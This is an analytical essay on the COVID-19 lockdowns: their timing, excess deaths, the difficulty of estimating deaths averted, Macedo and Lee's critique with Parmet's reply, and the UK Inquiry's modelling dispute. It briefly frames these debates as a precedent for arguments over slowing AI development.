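# The backlash against COVID-19 restrictions, and what it implies for calls to slow AI

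## What governments did, and what it means to judge it afterwards

From early 2020 until the spring of 2022, governments across the world restricted ordinary life to slow the spread of COVID-19. They closed schools, shops and restaurants, told people to stay at home and limited who could meet whom. Many people have since come to think that these measures were excessive, especially the school closures and long lockdowns. That judgement has shown up in laws, elections and how far people trust experts. "Backlash" usually refers to this lasting political reaction against the restrictions and the people who imposed them.

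The debate over COVID-19 restrictions returned in 2026 because both sides of the argument over pausing or slowing the training of more capable AI models cite it as a precedent. Like the lockdowns, a slowdown would mean accepting visible losses now to avoid a harm that may never appear, so how people judge the lockdowns is relevant to how they would judge a slowdown.

### Advice, orders and closures

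A non-pharmaceutical intervention is any measure against an epidemic other than drugs and vaccines. The term covers masks, isolation of the sick, border controls, school closures and the confinement of a whole population to its homes, so a claim that "the interventions" worked or failed means little until the reader knows which ones. A lockdown is one of the most restrictive interventions, a legal order to stay at home or to close most workplaces and gathering places. Voluntary distancing is not a lockdown, even when a government urges it, and neither is a school closure on its own.

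The first weeks in England show why the distinction between advice and legal orders matters. According to Full Fact's *When did lockdown begin in the UK?*, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked people on 16 March 2020 to stop non-essential contact, which he called advice, and told them on 23 March that they must stay at home. The regulations that gave most of this legal force began at 1pm on 26 March. The Inverness Courier's *Timeline of Covid-19 lockdown restrictions in the UK* also records an announcement on 18 March that schools would close to all pupils except the children of key workers. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, has dated the lockdown to 16 March, a week before the order and ten days before the law. When infections are rising fast, the start date one picks changes how much of the later fall one credits to compulsion rather than to people who had already changed their habits.

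Under the order, people could leave home for only a few purposes, non-essential shops closed and the government banned public gatherings of more than two people, according to the Health Foundation, a British health charity. Police could fine people £60 for a first offence, doubling for repeat offences up to £960. By January 2021 the maximum fine for repeat offenders in England was £6,400, and people who broke the rules on gatherings could be fined £10,000, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* report. A UK parliamentary committee noted that ministers imposed the lockdowns under a 1984 public health act, through regulations that often took effect before Parliament had approved them.

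Other governments chose differently, and the five places below cover most of the range.

| Place | Stay-at-home orders and business closures | In-person schooling |
|---|---|---|
| England | Order of 23 March 2020, eased from May, regulations revoked 4 July; second lockdown 5 November to 2 December 2020; third from early January 2021, with the stay-at-home rule ending on 29 March | Closed to most pupils after 20 March 2020; some year groups back from 1 June, all in September; closed to most again from 5 January to 8 March 2021 |
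| United States | No national order; most states issued one between 19 March and early April 2020 and lifted it by June; a few never did | Closed almost everywhere from mid-March 2020 to the end of the school year; after that, states and districts decided |
| Sweden | No stay-at-home order; gatherings limited to 50 people from late March 2020 and to eight from late November | Open for under-16s, apart from local closures; remote for upper secondary pupils from mid-March to mid-June 2020 and for much of the following winter |
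| Germany | Limits on contact from 22 March 2020, with stay-at-home orders in some states; restaurants closed again from 2 November and most shops from 16 December, into spring 2021 | Closed from mid-March 2020, with a phased return from late April; closed or partly closed again from mid-December into spring 2021 |
| New Zealand | Strictest level from 25 March to 27 April 2020, next strictest to 13 May; national lockdown again from 17 August 2021, lasting in Auckland until early December | Closed from late March 2020, all pupils back on 18 May; closed again from August 2021, in Auckland into October or November |

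Sweden imposed more restrictions than its reputation suggests. *Excess mortality due to Covid-19?*, a comparison of Sweden, Germany and Spain, describes the Swedish approach as far less restrictive than those elsewhere in Europe but by no means free of restrictions. Sweden stood out for its reliance on persuasion. Boin et al. (2021) write in *Governing the Pandemic* that a government draws on existing trust when it persuades people to make large sacrifices, but may erode that trust if it forces them.

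The American figures combine two or three different policies, because governors set the rules. California ordered its residents to stay at home on 19 March 2020, but South Dakota never did. Florida required its schools to offer in-person teaching from August 2020, while Los Angeles did not start bringing pupils back until April 2021. Germany's states also ran their own schools, but a federal law of April 2021 imposed restrictions where the local infection rate was above a set level and lifted them once the rate had stayed below it for five working days. Such a rule has an exit condition, which is a test stated in advance that ends the restriction when it is met. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, none of the UK's four governments had a strategy in March 2020 for when or how to leave the first lockdown.

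Estimates of how long schools closed depend on what counts as closure. By early June 2021, about 65 weeks after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic, UNESCO had counted 27 weeks of full or partial closure in the United Kingdom. The Economics Observatory, which reported the count, gave a world average of 39 weeks, with 56 in the United States and 61 in Nepal. A typical American child did not miss 56 weeks of school, because the total includes partial closures. Under UNESCO's definitions, set out in the United Nations report *COVID-19 and school closures*, a country is "fully closed" when closures affect most or all pupils, and "partially closed" when schools are shut in some regions or for some grades, or are working at limited capacity. A week can therefore count towards a country's total even if schools in some of its states are teaching in person. By the same rule, Sweden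 was partially closed in months when nearly every child under 16 could go to class.

Calendar dates are a rougher measure but a less misleading one. Most English pupils were at home for at least ten weeks in 2020, many of them until September, and for another nine in early 2021. New Zealand's first closure lasted about eight weeks, part of which was school holiday. *International comparisons of school policies* (2020), by DELVE, a research group convened by the Royal Society, reports that schools there were open without mandatory distancing from 9 June. Germany's closures were more like England's. It had begun a partial reopening by late April 2020, while Singapore was extending its closures, according to a World Bank survey from the time.

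### The toll

Governments reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2023, but the true toll was much higher. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates excess mortality over those years at 22.1 million. Excess mortality is the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict, whatever their recorded cause, so it includes people who died of COVID-19 without being tested. The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths and global mortality 17.9% above the expected level. By 2023 the excess had fallen to 3.3 million. These deaths occurred with restrictions, and later vaccines, in place.

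Excess deaths have limits as a measure. WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) explains that the total includes deaths from other conditions that overburdened hospitals could not treat, and is lower because some deaths were avoided, such as those in road accidents on emptier roads. The total also includes any deaths that the restrictions themselves caused, which is partly why *The Swedish COVID-19 approach*, a study broadly favourable to Sweden, uses the measure. For much of the world, the figure is estimated with a statistical model. Of an estimated 61 million deaths from all causes in 2023, governments reported the cause of only about 21 million to the WHO.

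The five places fared very differently. *Lessons learned and lessons missed*, a study of 40 industrialised countries over 52 weeks before mass vaccination, found that deaths were at least 20% above the level expected without a pandemic in the United States, and 15 to 20% above it in England and Wales. In New Zealand, as in Australia and Iceland, deaths were 3 to 6% below that level. For Germany, *Beyond death counts* estimates 164,382 excess deaths from 2020 to 2023.

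Sweden is hard to judge because its record depends on the years counted. *How did Sweden Fail the Pandemic?*, which used figures for 2020, found a rate of registered COVID-19 deaths four to ten times that of the other Nordic countries, though lower than Britain's and Spain's. Sweden compares better when 2021 and 2022 are included. *The Swedish COVID-19 approach* puts its excess deaths for 2020 to 2022 at 158 per 100,000 people, against a median of 351 across 42 European countries. *The aftermath of COVID-19* finds similar levels in Sweden, Norway and Denmark over the same three years, and twice that level in Finland.

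Countries with similar three-year totals can still differ in when the deaths occurred. *Sweden's excess mortality in 2020–2022 and reporting in the media* reports that about 60% of Sweden's excess deaths occurred in 2020, while none of Norway's did and four fifths of Norway's occurred in 2022. If Sweden's excess deaths had followed Norway's timing, roughly 7,000 people who died in 2020 would have lived beyond that year. How much that matters depends on how much longer they would have lived, which a three-year total cannot show.

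The choice of baseline also affects how countries compare. Measured against average deaths in 2017–2019, three-year excess mortality was 5.0% in Norway and 4.4% in Sweden, so Sweden did slightly better. *The Swedish COVID-19 approach* reverses the order, with rates per 100,000 of 129 for Norway and 158 for Sweden. Germany had 20% more people aged 80 or over in 2020 than in 2016, so comparing its deaths with a plain average of past years counts some of the effect of ageing as excess. Differences of a percentage point or two between countries are probably not worth arguing over, but the gap between New Zealand and the United States is too wide for any choice of baseline to explain.

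### The number nobody can observe

None of these figures measures how many lives the restrictions saved. Researchers can only estimate that, because nobody can observe how many people would have died without the restrictions.

It helps to keep three numbers apart. Let *E* be the deaths expected in a year without a pandemic, *A* the deaths that actually occurred, and *C* the deaths that would have occurred in the pandemic without the measure. Then

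excess deaths = *A* − *E*

deaths averted = *C* − *A*

*Community factors and excess mortality in the COVID-19 pandemic* gives 583,255 deaths in England in the first year of the pandemic, about 100,000 more than the yearly average of 483,447 over the previous five years. If, to use purely illustrative figures, 600,000 people would have died without the lockdowns, then the lockdowns prevented about 17,000 deaths. If 800,000 would have died, they prevented about 217,000. The excess is the same in both cases, so a high death toll does not prove that restrictions failed, nor does a low one prove that they succeeded or were unnecessary.

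*C* should describe a population distancing voluntarily to some unknown degree, not one carrying on as normal. In March 2020, people were already under advice to keep apart, and many would have done so out of fear even without advice. Much of the dispute over how many deaths the restrictions averted is about how much people would have distanced without a legal order.

Comparing countries helps with this problem but does not solve it, because countries differ in much besides policy. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, which covers 193 jurisdictions, found that age-standardised excess mortality in 2020 and 2021 was 64.8 per 100,000 on islands and 194.3 elsewhere. New Zealand is an island country that also had an early, strict lockdown, and we cannot tell from its record alone how much its geography and its lockdown each contributed to the outcome.

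### What decision-makers knew at the time

Even a perfect estimate of what would have happened otherwise would not settle whether a decision was good, because the result depends on luck as well as on how well the person used the evidence available. Judging a decision purely by its result is called outcome bias. Hindsight bias is the related tendency to think, once the result is known, that it was foreseeable.

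The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, published its findings on political decision-making in November 2025, and they offer examples of how hard it is to avoid both. The inquiry found that containment had failed by 12 March 2020, but that scientists did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. According to the BBC, it also found that the chief medical officer was wrong to prefer waiting until the WHO had accepted that there was a pandemic, given how widely the virus was spreading. This seems to fault him for not acting on a fact he did not have. The criticism may still be fair, because the inquiry blames the ignorance partly on limited testing and weak surveillance, and a government can be responsible for what it failed to find out. But in that case the fault lies in the testing, for which other people were mostly responsible.

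Other criticisms don't depend on hindsight. CRAE's *Children in the Covid Inquiry Module 2 report*, a briefing by a children's rights group, stresses the finding that ministers closed schools without any formal assessment of the effect on children, which was a failing at the time, whatever the effect turned out to be. ISRM, a body for risk managers, goes further and argues that the inquiry's report is not an exercise in hindsight, because the warnings were visible at the time. This seems too strong as a general claim, because although some warnings were visible, there were no doubt also reassurances that few people now remember.

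The inquiry's treatment of late 2021 is a better model, because it applies the same test to a choice that turned out tolerably as one would want for a choice that turned out badly. The four governments relied on vaccines and avoided heavier restrictions, and the worst did not happen. The inquiry still calls the approach risky, because the result would have been disastrous if the vaccines had been less effective or the Omicron variant as severe as earlier ones.

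### Three complaints that people merge

"Lockdowns were a mistake" can mean at least three things, and each calls for different evidence.

It can mean that the measures did not work, that is, that roughly as many people would have died without them. This claim does not depend on how much harm the measures caused. It has to be made separately for each measure, because someone might be right that a ban on meeting outdoors did nothing but wrong to say the same about closing bars.

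Other critics grant that the measures saved lives but object to the harm they did to schooling, income, liberty or mental health. Assessing this objection requires an estimate of the deaths averted, an account of the harms, and a view of how to weigh them against each other. No epidemiological study can supply that last element, so two people may agree on every figure and still disagree about whether a measure was justified. It is inconsistent to claim both that a measure did nothing and that it saved lives but did too much harm, although it is easy to shift between these claims in an argument.

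Some critics think the restrictions were right at first but that governments kept them too long. That argument depends on what changed. In March 2020 there was no vaccine and testing was scarce. In December the United Kingdom became the first country to approve a vaccine. When a vaccine is a few months away, postponing an infection may well prevent a death, which is a reason to keep restrictions in place. Once the people most at risk have been vaccinated, the same restrictions protect far fewer of them while imposing much the same burden. These critics therefore need to say when the restrictions should have ended, and to give a reason that a government could have known at the time. The date may be different for school closures and stay-at-home orders.

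The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's main criticism, which fits none of the three, is that the governments acted so late that they had no choice but to impose the lockdown of 23 March. The Inquiry rejects the view that the lockdown was wrong, but it thinks earlier and lighter restrictions might have made it shorter or even unnecessary. Someone who accepts this criticism and someone who thinks there should never have been a lockdown could both tell a pollster that the government handled the pandemic badly.

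## The case that the restrictions were excessive

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, is probably the most careful argument that governments went too far. They argue that governments abandoned their own pandemic plans, copied China's lockdown of Wuhan, failed to weigh the downsides, drove out dissent and put the heaviest burden on people who could not work from home. They also argue that, vaccines aside, there is no good evidence that the measures reduced deaths. Macedo calls himself a Democrat and "fairly progressive" in an Undark interview, *Did Scientists and the Media Get Covid All Wrong?*, and neither author is an obvious opponent of the people they criticise.

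The claims about plans, Wuhan, costs and dissent are about how people made decisions, so they could be true even if the measures saved many lives. The claim about deaths is about results. The claim about who bore the burden is about both, so it depends partly on whether the measures worked.

The chief reply is Wendy Parmet's *Reflections and Revisionism* (2026), an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*. Parmet, who teaches public health law at Northeastern University, has a stake in the dispute, because Macedo and Lee criticise an open letter she helped to write in March 2020. She concedes that their criticisms "often bite" and that the restrictions were less effective than many people had hoped. But she thinks Macedo and Lee put nearly all the blame on one side and understate how dangerous the virus was before vaccines.

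### The plans made before 2020

Lee relies heavily on a 2019 WHO report about non-pharmaceutical interventions. She told Brangham and Fecteau for the PBS NewsHour that the report reviewed business closures, school closures and the other options, and found the evidence for each to be poor. In the same interview, Macedo said the earlier plans also warned that officials would reach for stringent measures to show that they were in charge. The plans urged officials to be frank with the public about how thin the evidence was and about the harm the measures were certain to cause.

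The plans were less uniform than this suggests. In a talk covered in the Harvard Gazette's *What we still need to learn from pandemic*, Macedo himself described a 2006 federal plan that favoured closing schools because modellers expected closures alone to halve peak death rates. Parmet adds that in 2017 the Obama administration strengthened the federal government's power to impose such measures, a change Macedo and Lee leave out.

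Even the 2019 report supports the critics' case less than it first seems to. According to Lee, the report advised against four measures in all circumstances: contact tracing, quarantine of people exposed to infection, entry and exit screening, and border closure. Most critics now object to school closures and stay-at-home orders, which are not on that list. Poor evidence for a measure also does not show that the measure fails.

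Parmet thinks that Macedo and Lee have misread what experts like her opposed before 2020. She and others objected to quarantines and travel bans aimed at particular people, because governments had often used them against groups they already disliked. In the early twentieth century, for example, American officials rounded up women they suspected of spreading sexually transmitted infections. The experts wanted safeguards against discrimination and did not want highly restrictive, targeted measures to be the first resort, but they had not rejected every measure that applied to a whole community. If she is right, supporting community-wide closures in March 2020 did not reverse their earlier position.

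This reply is only half convincing. The open letter, which hundreds of scholars signed on 2 March 2020, warns about scapegoating. But a sympathetic review of Macedo and Lee's book for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes a passage from the letter warning that mandatory quarantines and regional lockdowns can undermine trust and "have large societal costs". A regional lockdown applies to everyone in the region, so this warning covers more than scapegoating. Any signatory who supported lockdowns a few weeks later had therefore changed their mind, at least about the balance of harms and benefits. There is nothing wrong with that when the facts were changing so fast, provided they explained why. Macedo and Lee's complaint is largely that the experts did not.

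### Wuhan's example

Macedo and Lee trace the change to a WHO mission that visited China from 16 to 24 February 2020. Its report praised the Chinese strategy and recommended it to the rest of the world. Macedo told Undark that taking the Chinese authorities' claims on trust was "a kind of malfeasance". According to the Cato Institute review, one of the mission's leaders said the people of Wuhan were cooperating without being forced, although journalists had reported earlier that month that residents had been welded into their apartments. Italy then locked down. Modellers at Imperial College London projected 2.2 million American deaths by August 2020 if the United States took no such measures, and Macedo thinks this projection led to something like panic.

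Parmet answers that the United States never followed the Chinese model, and she considers "lockdown" a misleading word for what American states did. She is right that the American orders were less strict, but Macedo and Lee's point is about where the idea came from, and a government can adopt a much weaker version of a foreign idea. The mission's influence is harder to judge. Swedish officials could read the same report and did not order people to stay at home, so the mission cannot have been decisive on its own.

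### Costs outside health

Lee told Brangham and Fecteau that policymakers faced "uncertain benefits, but certain costs". She and Macedo say leading officials relied on models that counted only lives.

The most striking support for this case came from Francis Collins, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, until 2021. In July 2023 he debated Wilk Wilkinson, a trucking manager and podcaster, at a convention in Gettysburg, and said that public health people have a very narrow view of the right decision: "You attach infinite value to stopping the disease and saving a life." He said they attach "a zero value" to whether this disrupts people's lives, ruins the economy and keeps children out of school. Reason's *Ignoring 'Collateral Damage' Inflicted by COVID-19 Policies Was 'Really Unfortunate'* (2024) quotes these remarks and his admission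 that "we weren't really considering the consequences".

Collins still defended the overall response, according to Braver Angels (2024), the group that held the convention. In Science Friday's *Former NIH Director Reflects On Public Mistrust In Science* (2024), he described the failure mainly as poor communication, because officials had not explained how uncertain they were. The NIH also had no power to close schools. His remark is therefore strong evidence about the advice decision-makers received, but weaker evidence about how they used it.

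Parmet also points out that Macedo and Lee want experts to "stay in their lane", but epidemiologists who counted only infections and deaths may have been doing exactly that. Someone else then had to consider the other effects of restrictions, and it is unclear whether governors did. Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, said that the goal was to "save lives, period, whatever it costs". This suggests that he did not weigh those effects, although a politician's public statement is poor evidence of how he made decisions.

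Macedo and Lee go too far when they write that nobody developed models of the costs. The Cato Institute reviewer, who admires the book, calls the claim false and points to a survey of cost-benefit research that he co-wrote in June 2020. Macedo and Lee also complain of a "remarkable dearth" of academic events about trade-offs, but Parmet remembers taking part in many such discussions online.

Economists did not generally oppose the restrictions either. The Cato review also reports that about 80% of a group of fairly well-known economists agreed with a statement, dated 27 March 2020, that abandoning severe lockdowns while a resurgence of infections remained likely would do more total economic damage than keeping them. None disagreed. They may have been wrong, but they had considered the economic cost and thought a resurgent epidemic would be worse.

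### How people treated dissent

Macedo said in the talk that the Harvard Gazette covered that "disagreement was moralized prematurely," meaning that people came to see objections to the restrictions as a sign of bad character and so stopped answering them. He says several well-known people objected openly in March 2020. By April and May, a consensus had formed that government, science and journalism all needed to pull together, social media companies began to remove some posts that contradicted official messages, and dissent dwindled. He partly attributes this to the habit of describing the pandemic as a war.

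His best example again involves Collins. Three epidemiologists had proposed in the Great Barrington Declaration that people at minimal risk should live normally. In October 2020, Collins called them "fringe" in an email to Anthony Fauci, the White House's COVID-19 adviser, and asked for "a quick and devastating" published rebuttal. According to Reason, Collins has since said he regrets some of his language. Parmet finds the two men's efforts to quell the debate troubling.

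She does dispute how much the dissenters lost. She writes that by the summer of 2020 most governors were already much closer to the dissenters' position than to that of their academic opponents. This seems right, and it is compatible with what Macedo and Lee describe, because holding an opinion can hurt someone at a university even when state governments have adopted it as policy. The Harvard political scientist Paul Peterson makes a similar criticism in *Covid Crimes*, a friendly review of the book in Education Next. He writes that most ordinary people never took Fauci and Collins very seriously, and that they suffered more from the coercive powers of governors, mayors and school boards than from any loss of free speech.

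The authors worked from the public record and did not interview people, which is a limitation here. They told Undark that they had not specifically contacted the signatories of the John Snow Memorandum, a statement in support of the WHO's approach. Published statements and emails can show that Collins wanted a rebuttal, but they are weaker evidence of why so many other academics kept quiet.

### Who bore the burden

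Macedo and Lee argue that people who could work remotely, whom they call the "laptop class", shaped the restrictions and largely benefited from them, while essential workers went unprotected and long school closures did most harm to the least privileged families. Lee says essential workers were about a third of the workforce, and argues that the policy was therefore futile as well as unfair, since the virus was bound to keep spreading among people who still had to go to work. The futility argument is weaker, because an epidemic can slow even if a third of workers keep most of their usual contacts.

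Parmet replies that the laptop class is too mixed a group to have had a single outlook or interest. Some of its members looked after children in crowded apartments. Some of the most influential experts did not work remotely. Fauci, for example, kept treating patients. Her main correction on the law is that governors decided how strict the rules would be, and 26 of the 50 were Republicans. Many states reopened bars before schools. Nevada reopened casinos while it still restricted church services, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene. She takes this as a sign that the hospitality industry had influence too.

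Her larger objection is that Macedo and Lee count only the inequality that the restrictions caused, and not the greater harm the virus did to some groups, such as prisoners, immigration detainees and people with weakened immune systems. This matters for the argument about essential workers. A supermarket cashier would have gone to work with or without a lockdown. If the lockdown reduced infections, it made her safer, though not as safe as people at home. If it did not, she shared its burdens and got nothing in return. So whether the restrictions wronged her depends partly on whether they worked. That question matters much less to the complaint on behalf of a waiter who lost his job or a child without a quiet room to study in.

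The two sides also treat relief spending differently. Lee lists more than $5 trillion of it among the costs of the restrictions. Parmet points out that Congress used relief laws to pay for sick leave, unemployment benefits and food aid for the people whom Macedo and Lee describe as forgotten. Both descriptions are fair, but voluntary distancing would have made some of the spending necessary even without the restrictions.

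### Whether stricter states had fewer deaths

To judge whether the restrictions worked, Lee compared the 50 American states. In the spring of 2020, 43 governors issued stay-at-home orders, and Democratic states kept theirs 2.5 times as long as Republican ones. Yet she found no statistically significant difference in COVID-19 mortality between the stricter and laxer states by the time vaccination began, even after controlling for the shares of residents who were elderly, obese or uninsured. By January 2023, mortality was nearly 30% higher in the Republican-led states, but Lee attributes the gap to what happened after vaccines arrived.

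"We can't say that they didn't have an effect," she told Undark. She says only that the evidence does not establish a systematic benefit. People who cite the book as proof that lockdowns did nothing claim more than she does.

Parmet leaves the statistics to epidemiologists but raises two doubts about Macedo and Lee's comparison of states. Infections cross state lines, so a lax state can spread cases to a stricter neighbour, and the comparison does not seem to control for how far people obeyed the rules. Either problem could hide a real effect. She also cites studies that found fewer deaths where restrictions were tighter. Nearly every state had a stay-at-home order at first, so the comparison mostly tests whether keeping restrictions for longer helped. It is relevant to the complaint that lockdowns lasted too long, but offers little evidence about the first few weeks.

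### The House subcommittee and the schools

*After Action Review of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, includes the heading "Unscientific COVID-19 Lockdowns Caused More Harm Than Good". The five findings under it concern the economy, mental health, children's development, physical health and vaccine passports. None of them is about how many lives the lockdowns saved, so they cannot support the heading's comparison of harm and good.

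The subcommittee makes a stronger case when it criticises how officials reached their decisions. According to the House Oversight Committee's *FINAL REPORT* (2024), a summary of the findings, Fauci testified that the advice to stay six feet apart "sort of just appeared". The summary also credits President Trump's travel restrictions with saving lives. That is hard to reconcile with Lee's use of the 2019 WHO report, which, by her account, advised against closing borders in any circumstances.

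Party loyalty probably explains some of the difference in tone. The Hill's *House COVID-19 panel releases final report* notes that Republicans controlled the panel. Two years earlier, the Democratic staff of a previous House subcommittee had blamed underfunding and poor preparation and criticised the Trump administration, according to NACCHO, an association of local health officials.

The critics' case meets less resistance on schools. The subcommittee found that the science never justified prolonged closures, because children were unlikely to become seriously ill or to contribute to the spread. It also found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, had shown draft reopening guidance to a teachers' union and accepted its edits. The journalist David Zweig, who testified at the subcommittee's hearing on school closures in March 2023, later criticized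 the decisions to keep schools closed in his book *An Abundance of Caution: American Schools, the Virus, and a Story of Bad Decisions* (2025). Parmet herself concedes that policymakers often undervalued the interests of schoolchildren.

At least for the later closures, this criticism rests on evidence that was available at the time. Lee told her Harvard audience that schools across the South, the Plains and the Mountain West reopened in the autumn of 2020, but that nearly half the country's public schools were still closed in March 2021. By then, officials in the closed districts had been able to watch American schools teach in person for about six months, and Swedish schools for a year.

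## What official inquiries found: late starts and slow exits

The official inquiries that have reported mostly fault governments for doing too little at first and acting too late, whereas Macedo and Lee think governments did too much. New Zealand's inquiry adds a criticism closer to theirs, that some restrictions were right at the start but lasted too long. Someone who accepts both findings would want restrictions that start sooner and end sooner.

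### The British verdict

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry was the bluntest about delay. In its Module 2 report of November 2025, it described the response of the four UK governments as a repeated case of "too little, too late", though it accepted that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 saved lives.

The Inquiry found that by 13 March 2020 it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated, and that merely slowing the spread would risk overwhelming the health service. Baroness Hallett concludes that the lockdown of 23 March had become inevitable and should have come a week earlier. This criticism does not rest only on hindsight, because evidence that the initial approach was failing was already available.

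Her other criticism, that a lockdown might have been avoided if the advice of 16 March had come sooner, is more open to the charge of hindsight, since officials did not know before 13 March how far the virus had spread. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, says that experts "advised us to do almost nothing" because the country would reach herd immunity by September. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that he accuses the Inquiry of rewriting history. The two accounts are similar on this point, because Hallett also found that government scientists underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and at first advised holding restrictions back until nearer the peak.

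The Inquiry's case is stronger for the autumn, when ministers had already been through one wave. Hallett calls it "inexcusable" that they repeated the mistakes of the spring. She thinks a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in England in late September or early October might have shortened or even prevented the national lockdown that began on 5 November. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but did not start its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. Northern Ireland's ministers chose four weeks of restrictions when their advisers had asked for six. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures, which the Inquiry credits with slowing the growth in cases and avoiding a nationwide lockdown that autumn. One country's experience is weak evidence, but it shows that acting early was possible.

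In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Hallett said that the Inquiry "does not advocate for national lockdowns, far from it", and called them a draconian restriction of liberty with devastating consequences. According to the BBC, she found that they left lasting scars, brought ordinary childhood to a halt, delayed treatment for other illnesses and worsened inequality. She argues that these harms are a reason to act early, because she thinks early and lighter measures are the best way to avoid a lockdown.

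### What a week is worth

Delay is costly because epidemics grow exponentially. Suppose infections double every *T* days. If a government acts *d* days earlier, the number of infections when it acts is smaller by a factor of

2^(*d*/*T*)

If infections double every 3.5 days, they quadruple in a week, so acting a week earlier means starting from a quarter as many infections. If infections then decline at the same rate as they would have after a later start, there are a quarter as many on every later day, and in the end a quarter as many deaths.

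The factor is sensitive to the doubling time. Dropkin (2020), in *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0*, used death records to estimate that the British epidemic initially doubled every 2.7 days, which would make the factor for one week about 6. With a doubling time of five days, it would be only about 2.6.

The Inquiry's best-known estimate is much smaller than a factor of 4: locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by about 23,000, or 48%. The estimate comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), a study by a group at Imperial College London that included Neil Ferguson. The group modelled transmission in care homes, hospitals and the wider community, fitted the model to the data for each English region, and reran it with different lockdown dates. In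 the model, locking down a week earlier cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a range from 15,900 to 38,400. Even a fall to 15,900 would be less than a fourfold reduction.

Care homes probably explain much of the gap. Knock and colleagues estimate that infections in the community fell during lockdown, while transmission inside care homes kept rising until between 31 March and 20 April, depending on the region. Ordering everyone else to stay indoors did little to stop the virus once it was inside a home. Care home deaths made up about 28% of the total. If, as an extreme case, an earlier lockdown had prevented none of these deaths and three quarters of all the others, total deaths would have fallen by 54%, close to the modelled 48%.

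A second model supports this reading. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used confirmed cases to simulate starting both voluntary distancing and the lockdown a week earlier. Cases fell by 74%, almost exactly the factor of 4 in the simple calculation. It estimates about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, a reduction well above Knock and colleagues' figure. In this model, the earlier full lockdown could also have been shorter, lasting 35 days instead of 69.

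Neither figure is an estimate of how many fewer people would have died in the whole pandemic. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier first lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions had also come earlier, presumably because fewer people would have had immunity. The BBC notes that the Inquiry does not claim the UK's total of 227,000 deaths would have been lower.

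Using the same model, Knock and colleagues estimate that starting a week later would have raised first-wave deaths to 132,800, but that relaxing the lockdown two weeks later than England did would have prevented only 8,300 deaths by early December. A day of lockdown gained at the start therefore prevented more than five times as many deaths as a day added at the end would have. They estimate that relaxing two weeks earlier would have led to 9,400 additional deaths, but the range is from 6,300 fewer to 26,800 more, which is consistent with no difference. These estimates give some support to the view that the first lockdown began too late and went on too long, although 8,300 deaths is not a trivial number.

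### The dispute over the 23,000

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics regulator, objected to how the Inquiry had presented the estimate. Its head, Ed Humpherson, makes two criticisms in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. One is that the Inquiry's executive summary overstates what any model can do when it says that modelling "has established" the reduction in deaths.

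The other, more important criticism is that the summary attributes the 23,000 to an earlier compulsory lockdown. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the model also moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The model therefore describes an England that began distancing on 9 March and locked down on 16 March, so it cannot show what an earlier lockdown alone would have achieved.

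In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded that the word "established" was too definite and said the Inquiry had tightened its checks on statistics in summaries. On the voluntary measures, he pointed out that Knock and colleagues' paper had not made its assumption clear, and argued that the correction "does not change the position" because Hallett had relied on all the evidence, not one model.

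That supports her general finding about timing better than the number. If only the order had moved, from 23 to 16 March, the gain would depend on how fast infections were growing during that week, after the government had told people to keep apart. If the advice had already lengthened the doubling time to seven days, ordering the lockdown a week earlier would have reduced infections by a factor of 2, not 4. If infections stopped growing partway through the week, the reduction would have been smaller still, though an earlier order might also have made them fall faster afterwards.

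Some statisticians think infections had stopped growing before the English lockdowns. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt Knock and colleagues' model to test its assumptions. An epidemic shrinks when *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects, is below 1. In the original model, *R* fell below 1 only with the full lockdowns. But the model represents changes in people's contacts by a line that can bend on only 12 dates, which its designers picked from the dates of government announcements and measures. If many people had started staying at home on 19 March, for example, the line could not have bent on that date.

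Wood and Wit used the data to determine where the line bends, and changed two assumptions about the timing of the illness to match the research that Knock and colleagues had cited. In their version, *R* was probably below 1 some days before each of the first two English lockdowns. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* works backwards from dates of death to dates of infection and reaches a similar result for the first lockdown.

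Wood and Wit also conclude that there is "no sound basis" for using the original model to say how many people would have died with a different lockdown date. A model can fit what happened without getting the causes right, but it needs the right causes to show what would have happened otherwise. This model does not separate key workers from people confined to their homes, and it leaves out infections that patients caught in hospital, which at times accounted for a quarter of hospital cases. Wood and Wit think other measures may have done much more than Knock and colleagues suggest, though they do not claim that lockdowns had no effect.

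If they are right, the Inquiry is probably wrong that a compulsory lockdown had become inevitable by 23 March, because infections may already have been falling as a result of advice, fear and the closure of schools and pubs on 20 March. Ministers could still have been right to impose the lockdown, since deaths lag infections by weeks and nobody could have seen the fall at the time. But they may also have acted too late. If milder measures were enough to bring infections down, the case for taking them sooner is stronger.

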